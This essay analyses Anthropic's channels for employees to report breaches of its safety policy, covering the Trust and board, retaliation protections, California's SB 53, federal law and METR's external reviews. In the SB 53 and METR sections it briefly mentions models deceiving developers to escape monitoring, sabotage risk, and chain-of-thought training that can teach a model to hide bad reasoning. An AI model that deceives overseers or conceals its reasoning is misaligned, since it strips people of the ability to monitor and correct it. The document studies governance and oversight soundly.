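The Trust has a right to be consulted on changes to the RSP, but the board can approve a change that every trustee opposes. Consultation may still alert the trustees to a breach, because a company sometimes rewrites a rule that it has just broken. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late, then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It publicly gave a plausible reason for the change, which was that rushing made the tests worse. A trustee who receives such a proposal can ask whether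 anyone has recently missed the old deadline.

### The directors and the trustees

The remaining route is through the board. Directors receive the quarterly updates, and the Trust elects some of the directors. The RSP does not address whether a director may show an update to the trustees. A director who keeps an update confidential can still press management about a report, and the trustees can replace him if they think he ignores reports.

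How well this works depends on how many directors the Trust has chosen. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the board had seven seats as of October 7, 2026, before the planned sale of shares:

| Director | Position | Who elects the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board | Common stockholders |
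| Yasmin Razavi | Not an executive | Preferred stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | Lead independent director | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Member of the safety and risk committee | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Member of the safety and risk committee | The Trust |
| Vacant | | The Trust |

On this account, the Trust has a right to four board seats but fills only three, after briefly filling all four. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, describes the changes in a discussion of the Trust's influence. When Narasimhan joined the board on April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. That majority ended 38 days later, on May 22, when Jay Kreps, also appointed by the Trust, left the board.

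It is not certain that Liddell holds a Trust seat. Kingston noticed that Anthropic did not credit the Trust when it announced Liddell's appointment in February, and thought the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei as one of the Trust's directors. If so, an executive would hold a seat meant to provide independent oversight. The later post by loops places Liddell in a Trust seat and Daniela Amodei in one that common stockholders fill. This seems more plausible, but it is not conclusive.

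The vacancy could matter in a dispute over a breach. With six directors, the board can split three to three, and loops reports that the chief executive then breaks the tie. If the three directors in Trust seats wanted an outside investigation of a release and the other three did not, Dario Amodei would decide unless he stood aside, even though he and the RSO had approved the Risk Report behind the release.

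According to this account, both members of the safety and risk committee hold Trust seats. The committee would be a natural place to send noncompliance reports, but the RSP does not mention it. The quarterly updates go to the board, which includes the chief executive and the President.

In mid-2026, Kingston listed only three trustees: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah; Richard Fontaine, who works on national security policy; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. But Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, was joining the Trust, so either he had left within months or Kingston's list was incomplete. It is unclear who fills the rest of the Trust's five places.

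### What the registration statement changes

According to the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026, the Trust has power over directors but no vote on most other stockholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. A trustee who learned of a breach could not order Anthropic to withdraw a model.

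The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Anthropic had already chosen this limit by November 2023. Soon after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive that month, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust could not remove the CEO, the President or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with the company during the Trust's design, thought the founders wanted stability above all, but that a crisis like OpenAI's could still happen at Anthropic.

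In the proposed structure, the Trust elects three directors by itself and other stockholders elect three, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The Trust needs the seventh director for its promised majority. It nominates that director, but nobody can appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so its account deserves some caution. But thezvi also describes one of the Trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest, and Reuters reports that Daniela Amodei will sit on the nominating committee.

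If that account is right, the Trust can fill only three of the seven board seats without the founders' agreement. Those three directors could raise a noncompliance report at every meeting, but they would need a fourth vote to force an investigation or replace an executive. The founders could block any candidate for the seventh seat whom they expected to vote with the three.

#### Who can change the Trust's powers

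When Anthropic created the Trust, it allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It is unclear how that would work now. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation from before the share sale. Under that certificate, the Trust's special stock can be converted into ordinary shares only if the Trust and large majorities of several classes of stockholders agree. loops concluded that any means of dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

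The share sale would introduce new classes of stock, which thezvi reads as giving founders and employees together the power to overrule the Trust. The employees' special shares carry votes only on certain matters, roughly in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. An override would therefore need support from some of the people Anthropic asks to report breaches. This is only a modest protection, because early employees with large pledges would probably have far more votes than a recent hire who had just filed a report.

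These shares expire when the founders' special voting share does. thezvi expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left. So the trustees may be weakest in the next few years, while the founders still make most of the decisions that staff might report. Anthropic has also planned for someone not bound by its mission obtaining the Trust's stock. Reuters reports that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in that case.

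### The dispute over the Trust's independence

Anthropic sees the Trust as a check on a few large decisions. It says it wanted directors to have the right incentives "at key junctures", when its choices would have effects far beyond the company. On this view, the trustees don't need to read about every late document. They have no financial stake in a release, they receive regular briefings and staff criticism, and they can bring in a reviewer or replace a director if something looks wrong. Steady access to reports might also draw them into daily management, which the company has tried to avoid.

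Critics reply that the trustees can use these powers only if they know something is wrong, and most of what they know comes from the people they are supposed to check. The chief executive and the RSO send them the Risk Reports and the feedback, and the company briefs them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said in a report carried by Head Topics that the Trust could hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only to a limited extent.

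Some critics also doubt that the trustees have the right expertise. thezvi calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The original trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems from pursuing harmful goals. Kingston finds that the trustees' expertise now covers foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well, but the risk of losing control of AI less well.

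Trustees don't need to be AI experts to assess many noncompliance reports. A former judge is well qualified to decide whether someone skipped a required approval, and probably better at it than most AI researchers. The trustees would need help assessing reports of altered test results or a weakened filter, but they can ask for an external review.

The lack of information is the stronger objection, because trustees can't apply their expertise to a report they never hear about. It would also be easy to fix, since Anthropic could send the Trust the same quarterly updates it sends the board. The trustees would gain no power over daily management, but they would no longer have to rely on a director or a chance question in a briefing to learn that staff had reported a breach.

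## Protection against retaliation, in Anthropic's rules and in law

The routes to the board and the Trust are of little use if employees are afraid to report. In clause 4(4) of the RSP, Anthropic promises to "protect reporters from retaliation" and leaves the details to the reporting policy. California law offers stronger protection that courts can enforce, but it mostly covers people who report a violation of law or a very large danger, and many breaches of the RSP are neither.

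### What the reporting policy protects

The reporting policy protects employees who, in good faith, report suspected noncompliance, refuse to take part in it, or help with an investigation. Retaliation is adverse treatment of someone for any of these "protected activities".

A report is made in good faith, in the ordinary sense, if the reporter honestly believes it, even if she is wrong. Suppose an engineer reports that Anthropic has failed to publish a required analysis of an internal model, but the analysis was in a system card she had missed. The policy should protect her because her mistake was honest. It should not protect a colleague who had read the system card and filed the same report to embarrass a manager. A harder case is an employee who suspects a breach but never checks the website. She may be honest, but a manager who wanted to punish her could argue that a sincere reporter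 would have made such an easy check.

The protection for refusing matters most when a later report could not undo the harm. For example, a manager might ask an engineer to switch off the filters against biological weapons requests for a large customer and leave the change unrecorded. The latest Risk Report, however, describes the filters as covering everyone. The engineer can refuse on suspicion alone, but she cannot do so anonymously, and her manager may see the refusal as insubordination. It is also unclear how long she stays protected if the RSO then rules the change permissible. Anthropic might treat a second refusal, after the ruling, as an ordinary failure to do her job, even though her first was in good faith.

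The protection for helping an investigation covers witnesses, who can face as much risk as the person who made the report. For example, an employee who hands over notes from the meeting at issue can also become unpopular with colleagues.

Retaliation is easy to recognise when a company fires someone, demotes her or cuts her pay. A research company could also retaliate in subtler ways, such as leaving her out of meetings, moving her to a duller project or withdrawing her access to the model she was testing. A manager could take a critic off the list of people who receive unredacted Risk Reports and call it a security measure, and the critic might find it very hard to prove otherwise.

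The December 2025 version of the policy described internal reports of RSP noncompliance as legally protected. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) noted that this claim could have several legal bases, and that AIWI had yet to find out which one Anthropic meant. The basis matters because California employers can generally dismiss people at any time for any lawful reason. A whistleblower statute would protect an employee who reported a breach if the breach also broke a law. Otherwise, she might have to argue that Anthropic's written promise had become part of her employment contract. California courts sometimes accept such arguments, but the lawsuit would be expensive and its outcome uncertain.

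### Who enforces the promise

An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to a manager or to the People team, Anthropic's human resources department. Anthropic "may" discipline the person responsible. The policy does not name an independent adjudicator, a remedy for the victim or a deadline for a decision.

Suppose the engineer reports a missing analysis under her own name in September, and in October her manager takes her off the project, saying the team needs different skills. She can hardly complain to him. The People team can investigate, but it works for the same executives as he does and does not have to finish before the project ends. If it agrees with her, it may discipline the manager, but it is not required to give her the work back.

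Anthropic may well handle retaliation complaints better than the text requires, since a company of its size has good reasons to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. But an employee deciding whether to put her name on a report cannot count on that. The company could reassure her by letting a director or outside investigator decide these complaints within, say, 60 days, with the power to restore her job, pay and access.

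The RSP may offer a better route than the reporting policy. Clause 4(4) includes the promise to protect reporters, so retaliation against a reporter is itself noncompliance with the RSP. The engineer could therefore file a second formal report about what happened to her after the first. Anthropic would have to investigate it and tell the board about it, like any other report. The clause also requires corrective action, which could hardly mean leaving her in a worse job. The wording supports this reading, although Anthropic might prefer to treat her complaint as an ordinary employment dispute.

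### Regulators, journalists and the public

The policy permits employees to report violations of law to government authorities, and California law would not allow Anthropic to forbid this. But the RSP is voluntary, so a breach of it does not necessarily violate any law. If the company publishes a Risk Report a month late, it has broken a public promise but probably no law. If an employee reports this to California's attorney general, the attorney general may have no power to act, and the employee may have no legal protection for reporting it.

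The legal position changes if Anthropic has made a false statement about the breach. A company that tells the public its filters cover everyone when it knows they don't may be deceiving customers, regulators or investors, which several laws prohibit. An employee who wants to go to a regulator should therefore consider what the company has said about the matter, as well as whether it followed the RSP.

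She has much less protection if she talks to a journalist. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, protects employees who report violations of law to a government agency, to a person with authority over them or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Its list of protected recipients does not include newspapers. The law also protects testimony about violations to a public body holding an inquiry. That could soon matter more, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported signs that their investigations would include how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

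An employee who gives a journalist an unredacted Risk Report may breach her confidentiality agreement or violate trade secret law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who suspects that a breach of the RSP is also unlawful can therefore show the evidence to a lawyer before deciding what to do. The immunity does not cover giving it to the press.

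Former employees can speak publicly without risking dismissal. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns, spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, the day the company's shares began trading. But a company can still sue a former employee who has signed an agreement not to criticise it.

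### Non-disparagement agreements

A person who signs a non-disparagement agreement promises not to say negative things about a company, often in return for severance pay. These agreements became controversial in AI in May 2024, when journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign them or risk losing equity they had already earned.

A few weeks later Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, then the RSO, acknowledged in a July reply that some of the company's standard severance agreements had contained such terms. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the terms in June. He also said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the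 agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. He expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could disclose them. A former employee replied that his agreement had clearly forbidden him to discuss its existence.

Secrecy made the agreements more harmful, because outsiders who do not know about such agreements may take the silence of former staff as a sign that little is wrong. The company's answer also had to come from the officer who received reports of noncompliance, which is awkward.

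Anthropic wrote its new position into version 2.0 of the RSP that October, and it is now clause 4(5). Under it, Anthropic may not use non-disparagement terms to prevent or discourage current staff, former staff or job applicants from speaking publicly about safety. An agreement may still contain a non-disparagement clause, but the clause must let people raise safety concerns and reveal that it exists.

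In one respect this is broader than the promise to protect reporters. A "safety concern" does not have to involve noncompliance, so a former employee can publicly call a release reckless even if the RSP permitted it. In other respects the promise is narrow:

- It leaves confidentiality agreements alone. A former employee can criticise a Risk Report but cannot necessarily quote the redacted parts.
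- Anthropic can still restrict criticism that has nothing to do with safety, and it does not define the boundary. A complaint that the founders have too much control over the board could fall on either side.
- The clause does not mention contractors.
- It limits the contracts Anthropic can ask people to sign, but it does not guarantee that a current employee who criticises the company in public will keep her job.

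### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's main law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties.

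There has been some doubt about whether Anthropic meets this definition. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, listed OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. But developers do not always reveal how much computing power they use, and Anthropic is better placed than outsiders to know its own figure. Anthropic supported the law and has published the framework that the law requires, describing itself as one of the developers that should be transparent in this way. It would therefore find it difficult to argue later that the whistleblower provisions do not apply to it.

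#### Which employees it covers

The law most fully protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and certain cases where someone steals or changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

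LawAI points out that a court could read this definition broadly or narrowly. A broad reading might cover a large share of the company, since anyone in information security helps to prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. An employee whose job is near the boundary may not learn which reading applies until she is already in a lawsuit.

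The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluation firms. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but an analysis by the California Assembly lists their removal among the later amendments. LawAI regards their exclusion as a serious gap, because AI companies often use contractors to test their models for dangers. A contractor who works full time for one company could try to persuade a court that he is an employee.

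Section 1102.5 applies to workers in every industry, so it still protects employees outside the covered group when they report a violation of SB 53 or any other law. Covered employees also have the right to report a danger even when nobody has broken a law.

That right applies only if the danger is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. LawAI objects that, under this wording, an employee could not report a risk of 49 deaths, and a model could endanger hundreds of people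 in separate incidents without meeting the test.

The RSP lists automated AI research as a danger in its own right, but SB 53 does not. A covered employee who believed a model had crossed the RSP's automated-research threshold would have to explain how this could lead to a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control.

#### The anonymous internal process

Every large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable process for reporting anonymously inside the company. The table compares this requirement with the process Anthropic promises in the RSP.

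| | RSP clause 4(4) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | Possible noncompliance with the RSP | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers |
| Who has the right to use it | Staff | Covered employees |
| News for the reporter | None promised | A monthly update on the investigation and the company's response |
| News for the leadership | A quarterly update to the board | Disclosures and responses, shared with officers and directors at least quarterly |
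| Reports about leaders | If the RSO is accused, at least one recipient is a director | The company need not share the report with the officer or director it accuses |

The monthly update is probably the most useful addition for the reporter, who can go to the attorney general if the updates are poor. The directors should also learn more, because the company must give them the disclosures and responses themselves, and a count of reports would not meet that requirement.

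Sharing a detailed report with more executives raises the chance that one of them will guess who wrote it. The exception for accused leaders is also narrow. If a report accuses Dario Amodei, the law does not require Anthropic to share it with him, but Anthropic must still share it with his sister, who is both an officer and a director.

The duty to provide monthly updates applies only to reports on subjects that SB 53 covers. An employee who thinks that an event breached both the RSP and the law should say so in her report. If she mentions only the RSP, Anthropic could reasonably handle her report under clause 4(4) and tell her nothing more.

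A covered employee may use the internal process if she believes in good faith that her information points to a danger or violation, but SB 53's ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it. LawAI notes that an honest reporter with weak evidence could use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if her employer punishes her.

#### What a court can do

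The legal remedies are far stronger than those in the reporting policy. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, the employee must first show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if she had never reported anything.

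The engineer who lost her place on a project might point out that her manager praised her work in August, learned of her report in September and removed her in October. That could be enough for the first step. The manager's explanation that the team needed different skills would then have to be strongly persuasive, and a vague recollection would probably not be. The company would have a much better defence if he had written in July, before he knew of any report, that he planned to replace her.

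A court can order temporary relief for her before the final judgment if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court can also make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for violating the whistleblower rules, according to LawAI, compared with up to $1 million for violating the law's main duties. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with a market value of around $1 trillion. A lawsuit by the employee, which can bring damages and a public hearing, is a more serious deterrent.

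SB 53 also requires developers to tell covered employees about these rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports he has reviewed. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests.

#### Whether it reaches a breach of the RSP

A breach of the RSP does not by itself violate SB 53. The law requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". Anthropic meets this duty with its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from the RSP. The attorney general can seek a penalty if Anthropic breaks a promise in the compliance framework, but generally not if the promise appears only in the RSP.

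An employee could argue that the RSP is also a frontier AI framework. The statute defines one as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the RSP fairly well. But Anthropic has designated another document as its framework, and a court would probably accept that choice.

The RSP and the compliance framework may still contain some of the same promises. An employee who finds a breach of the RSP should therefore check whether the framework has a matching provision. If critics are right that the framework is weak on models used inside the company, she is least likely to find a match when the breach involves those models.

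The better argument will often be that Anthropic made a false statement. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The rule covers statements outside the compliance framework, so it should also apply to a Risk Report published under the RSP. If Anthropic described filters as active when it knew it had switched them off, it could violate SB 53 even though its promise to keep them was voluntary. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would excuse many honest errors.

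Anthropic can miss a deadline without saying anything false. Normally every three months, SB 53 requires large developers to give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But this duty covers only assessments that exist, so if Anthropic never wrote the analysis that the RSP required, it may have nothing to summarise, and the employee may have no violation to report.

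The law also protects refusing to take part more narrowly than Anthropic's policy does. SB 53's own whistleblower provisions protect disclosures. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who refuses to do something that would break a law, which is a harder test to meet than honestly suspecting a breach of the RSP. The engineer who declines to switch off the filters may therefore have to rely on the company's promise unless she can show that switching them off would have been illegal.

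### Federal and European law

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought its staff under the federal whistleblower laws for public companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities violations or certain kinds of fraud, whether to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Supreme Court has extended this protection to employees of a public company's contractors, some of whom SB 53 leaves out. The Dodd-Frank Act adds protection for people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can also pay them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million.

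These laws apply to breaches of the RSP only indirectly. A late Risk Report is not securities fraud, but if Anthropic told investors that it had followed its safety policy while its executives knew of a serious breach, an employee could have good reason to tell the SEC. She would have to show that the false statement was important to investors, which may be difficult because the prospectus already warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

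The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would fit the problem better. It has sponsors from both parties, led by the Republican Chuck Grassley, who introduced it in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees, as well as independent contractors, who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let others steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. A serious breach of the RSP could well be such a failure, even if it broke no other law, but a late document probably would not be.

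The bill would not pay rewards. Its supporters also want to counter restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says have a chilling effect. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but it was still pending on November 5. Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists AI whistleblower protections among the plans of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has since won a seat in the House. It also cautions that divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain.

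Staff in the European Union have different rights under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act, from August 2, 2026 under the original timetable. The directive covers contractors and, as LawAI observes, family members. In limited circumstances it also protects people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. It works through the national laws of member states, so it would not normally help an engineer in San Francisco. It also would not cover a report about a breach of the RSP unless the same conduct breached EU law.

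#### Whether Congress will displace California's law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and several proposals could do that. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Congress is the larger threat to SB 53.

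In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* notes that the draft also included whistleblower protections. Its safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. Trahan's office told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that this bill would make frontier safety a federal matter, replacing the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

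The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December 1. Trahan was reworking it to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Her version would probably leave SB 53's whistleblower provisions in place unless the federal ones were at least as strong. Under the original approach, section 1102.5 might remain in force as a general employment law, but employees could report violations of fewer state AI rules.

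### Three disclosures compared

In the invented cases below, each employee works for Anthropic in California and has reasonable cause to believe what she says.

| Disclosure | Company promise | Law |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator emails the RSO that a Risk Report is a month late. The compliance framework contains no such deadline, and Anthropic has made no false statement about it. | Clause 4(4) of the RSP: a prompt investigation and protection from retaliation | Probably no whistleblower statute. She might have a claim under her employment contract. |
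| A safety researcher tells the California attorney general that Anthropic published a description of its biological weapons filters that it knew to be false. | The reporting policy permits reports of violations of law to government authorities | SB 53 if she is a covered employee, and section 1102.5 even if she is not. Federal securities law could apply if she also told the SEC that Anthropic had misled investors. |
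| A product designer tells a newspaper that a release is reckless, although the RSP permits it. She reveals nothing confidential. | Clause 4(5) of the RSP: no non-disparagement agreement may stop her, but Anthropic does not promise that she will keep her job | Probably none of the whistleblower laws, because she reported no violation and went to the press |

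## What Anthropic, its staff and outside reviewers have disclosed about use

Anthropic has written protections for employees who report a breach, but there is little public evidence, in first-hand accounts or figures on reports, of what happens in practice. In 2024 an employee described going through the hotline without submitting a report, and in 2025 the company told an outside reviewer that it had received no reports of one particular kind.

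### An employee's account of the hotline

Anthropic announced the process in May 2024, in a post about its early experience with the RSP. The post mentioned the new anonymous channel to the RSO in a single sentence. Anthropic did not publish the reporting policy then.

Readers asked Anthropic to disclose more. One said that a company could make such an announcement even if its system were weak or fake, and suggested letting an outside auditor read the policy and say publicly whether it was good. An Anthropic employee replied that the document would prove little compared with whether staff saw reporting as a real option, and said that they did. The employee added that preparing internal documents for release took time and that someone might seize on a misreading of them.

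In another online discussion that year, an employee imagined having a concern about noncompliance and went through the steps:

1. The employee remembered that a mechanism existed but not the name of its internal link, and found it by searching a list of links that began with "rsp-".
2. The link led to a two-page policy, which explained its scope and procedure and linked to the outside reporting platform.
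3. The platform was open to anyone with the address, so staff could report from a personal device or after leaving the company.
4. A reporter would describe the problem, attach documents if she wished, and receive a random password for logging in later to add information or exchange messages.

The employee stopped with the cursor in the text box, so as not to file a nuisance report.

The employee's account is useful evidence that the link worked and the platform existed. But it could not show what a real reporter would worry about, such as how quickly anyone would read a report, whether the investigation would be fair, or what would happen if the reporter's identity leaked. Someone who discusses the hotline in public is also probably less afraid of the company than most people who would need it.

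While searching for the link, an employee who knew the system well enough to explain it to strangers could not recall what the link was called. The employee immediately added a few alternative names for it, which may have helped the next person find it.

The same employee did not expect to use the hotline for most concerns. Staff occasionally asked "just wanted to check" questions on the company's internal Slack, usually in channels open to their colleagues. For restricted projects, the employee would use a private channel and ask the team lead for access if necessary. The employee was very confident that Anthropic would welcome more serious concerns there too.

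If many staff behave this way, a small number of hotline reports could be a good sign, because people are settling problems openly. It could also mean that the board hears about few of those problems, because the quarterly updates it receives need only cover formal reports.

#### Who would receive a complaint about the chief executive

In 2024, reports went by default to Sam McCandlish, then the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff who did not trust him to handle a report could escalate it to the board, where Daniela Amodei was responsible for such reports. One reader wanted staff to be able to report to a director other than Daniela or Dario Amodei, in case the complaint was about Dario, the chief executive. An Anthropic employee thought going to Daniela would be fine, but accepted that complaining to her about her brother might be uncomfortable. The employee would email a different director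 in that case, and offered to suggest adding this option to the policy.

Other readers doubted that a different director would be enough. One asked whether anyone who could act on a criticism of the Amodeis would give it a fair hearing. Another argued that outsiders should assume a chief executive has effectively chosen the board unless they see evidence to the contrary. The Trust had formally selected Jay Kreps and investors had apparently selected Yasmin Razavi, which was some evidence to the contrary. The employee thought personal incentives were a poor guide to how directors behave, and would have been comfortable raising a concern with either Amodei directly.

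Outsiders would find this disagreement hard to settle. The employee described their experience with particular people, and that description may well have been accurate, but the readers wanted a procedure that would work even for someone with a worse relationship with those people. Anthropic did not widen the choice of recipients until the February 2026 revision, and it is unclear whether the 2024 exchange influenced the change.

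A reader also asked what would happen if only one person, or very few people, could have written a report. The employee answered that the company could do little about this beyond its strong commitment not to retaliate, and invited suggestions.

### What Anthropic told METR

In December 2025 AIWI wrote that Anthropic had "informally" given information about the use of its whistleblowing system in a review with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks. The information is one sentence in the appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published on October 28, 2025.

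Anthropic argued in a pilot report on sabotage risk that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the argument and asked for more detail in five areas. One of its questions was whether any employee had blown the whistle about the pilot report or the documents it depended on, such as the system card for Opus 4.

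Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies did apply to the pilot report. It also said it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance "related to sabotage risks or mitigations".

The disclosed figure of zero covers one category of report. Anthropic supplied it between August 20, 2025, when the official review began, and publication in late October. The published answer does not include a total for other kinds of report or the period it covers. It also predates the February 2026 revision, so it does not cover how the hotline has worked since the Integrity & Compliance team took it over.

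The answer was narrower than the question. Anthropic could truthfully have given it even if any of the following had happened:

- An employee reported through the hotline that someone had switched off the filters against biological weapons requests.
- A researcher complained to a manager that the pilot report was misleading, without alleging a breach of the RSP.
- An engineer asked on Slack whether a safeguard against sabotage was still running, and nobody treated the question as a report.
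- A member of staff went to a regulator without telling the company.

There is no evidence that any of these things happened. METR's review doesn't contain figures on how often staff used the system, though someone who read only AIWI's description might expect it to.

#### How far METR could check the answer

METR tried to check some of what Anthropic told it. It asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a set of statements about how the company had trained and tested the model. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose beliefs did not differ substantially from the company's answers.

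That interview provides almost no support for the statement about whistleblowing. The checklist had no item on the subject, and an ordinary employee would not normally know about a colleague's confidential report. To check the claim, METR would have had to see the hotline's records or question the people who handled them.

Another exchange in the same review shows that follow-up questions can produce better answers. Anthropic first indicated that it had put only negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad reasoning instead of abandoning it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company seems to have answered in good faith both times. METR describes no similar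 follow-up on staff reports.

METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, which would make claims about "not finding any concerning incidents" more convincing. METR was discussing the behaviour of AI models, but the advice applies just as well to staff reports. A company may receive no reports because it has had no breaches or because its employees are too frightened to report them.

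Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement but made no changes. METR understood the review as a way to protect confidential information, and the review did not change its conclusions. The disclosure is therefore weak mainly because METR asked little about the subject and Anthropic answered narrowly.

### The external reviews of 2026

METR published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments in 2026. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for that review, but the published version does not mention whistleblowing. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, does not mention it either. METR may have asked about staff reports privately for either review, but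 if so, it did not publish an answer.

METR had very different levels of access for its two autumn reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight", so they could not have checked a claim about the hotline against its records. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. That access might be enough to verify figures on staff reports, but METR was examining how much AI was speeding up AI research.

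| Review published | Main material METR received | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted pilot report, further written and spoken answers, one structured staff interview | Review for confidential information; no changes |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026 | Non-public supplement, including staff survey questions | Could redact or veto; no redactions |
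| October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Could redact or veto; no redactions |
| November 2026 | Private Risk Report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |

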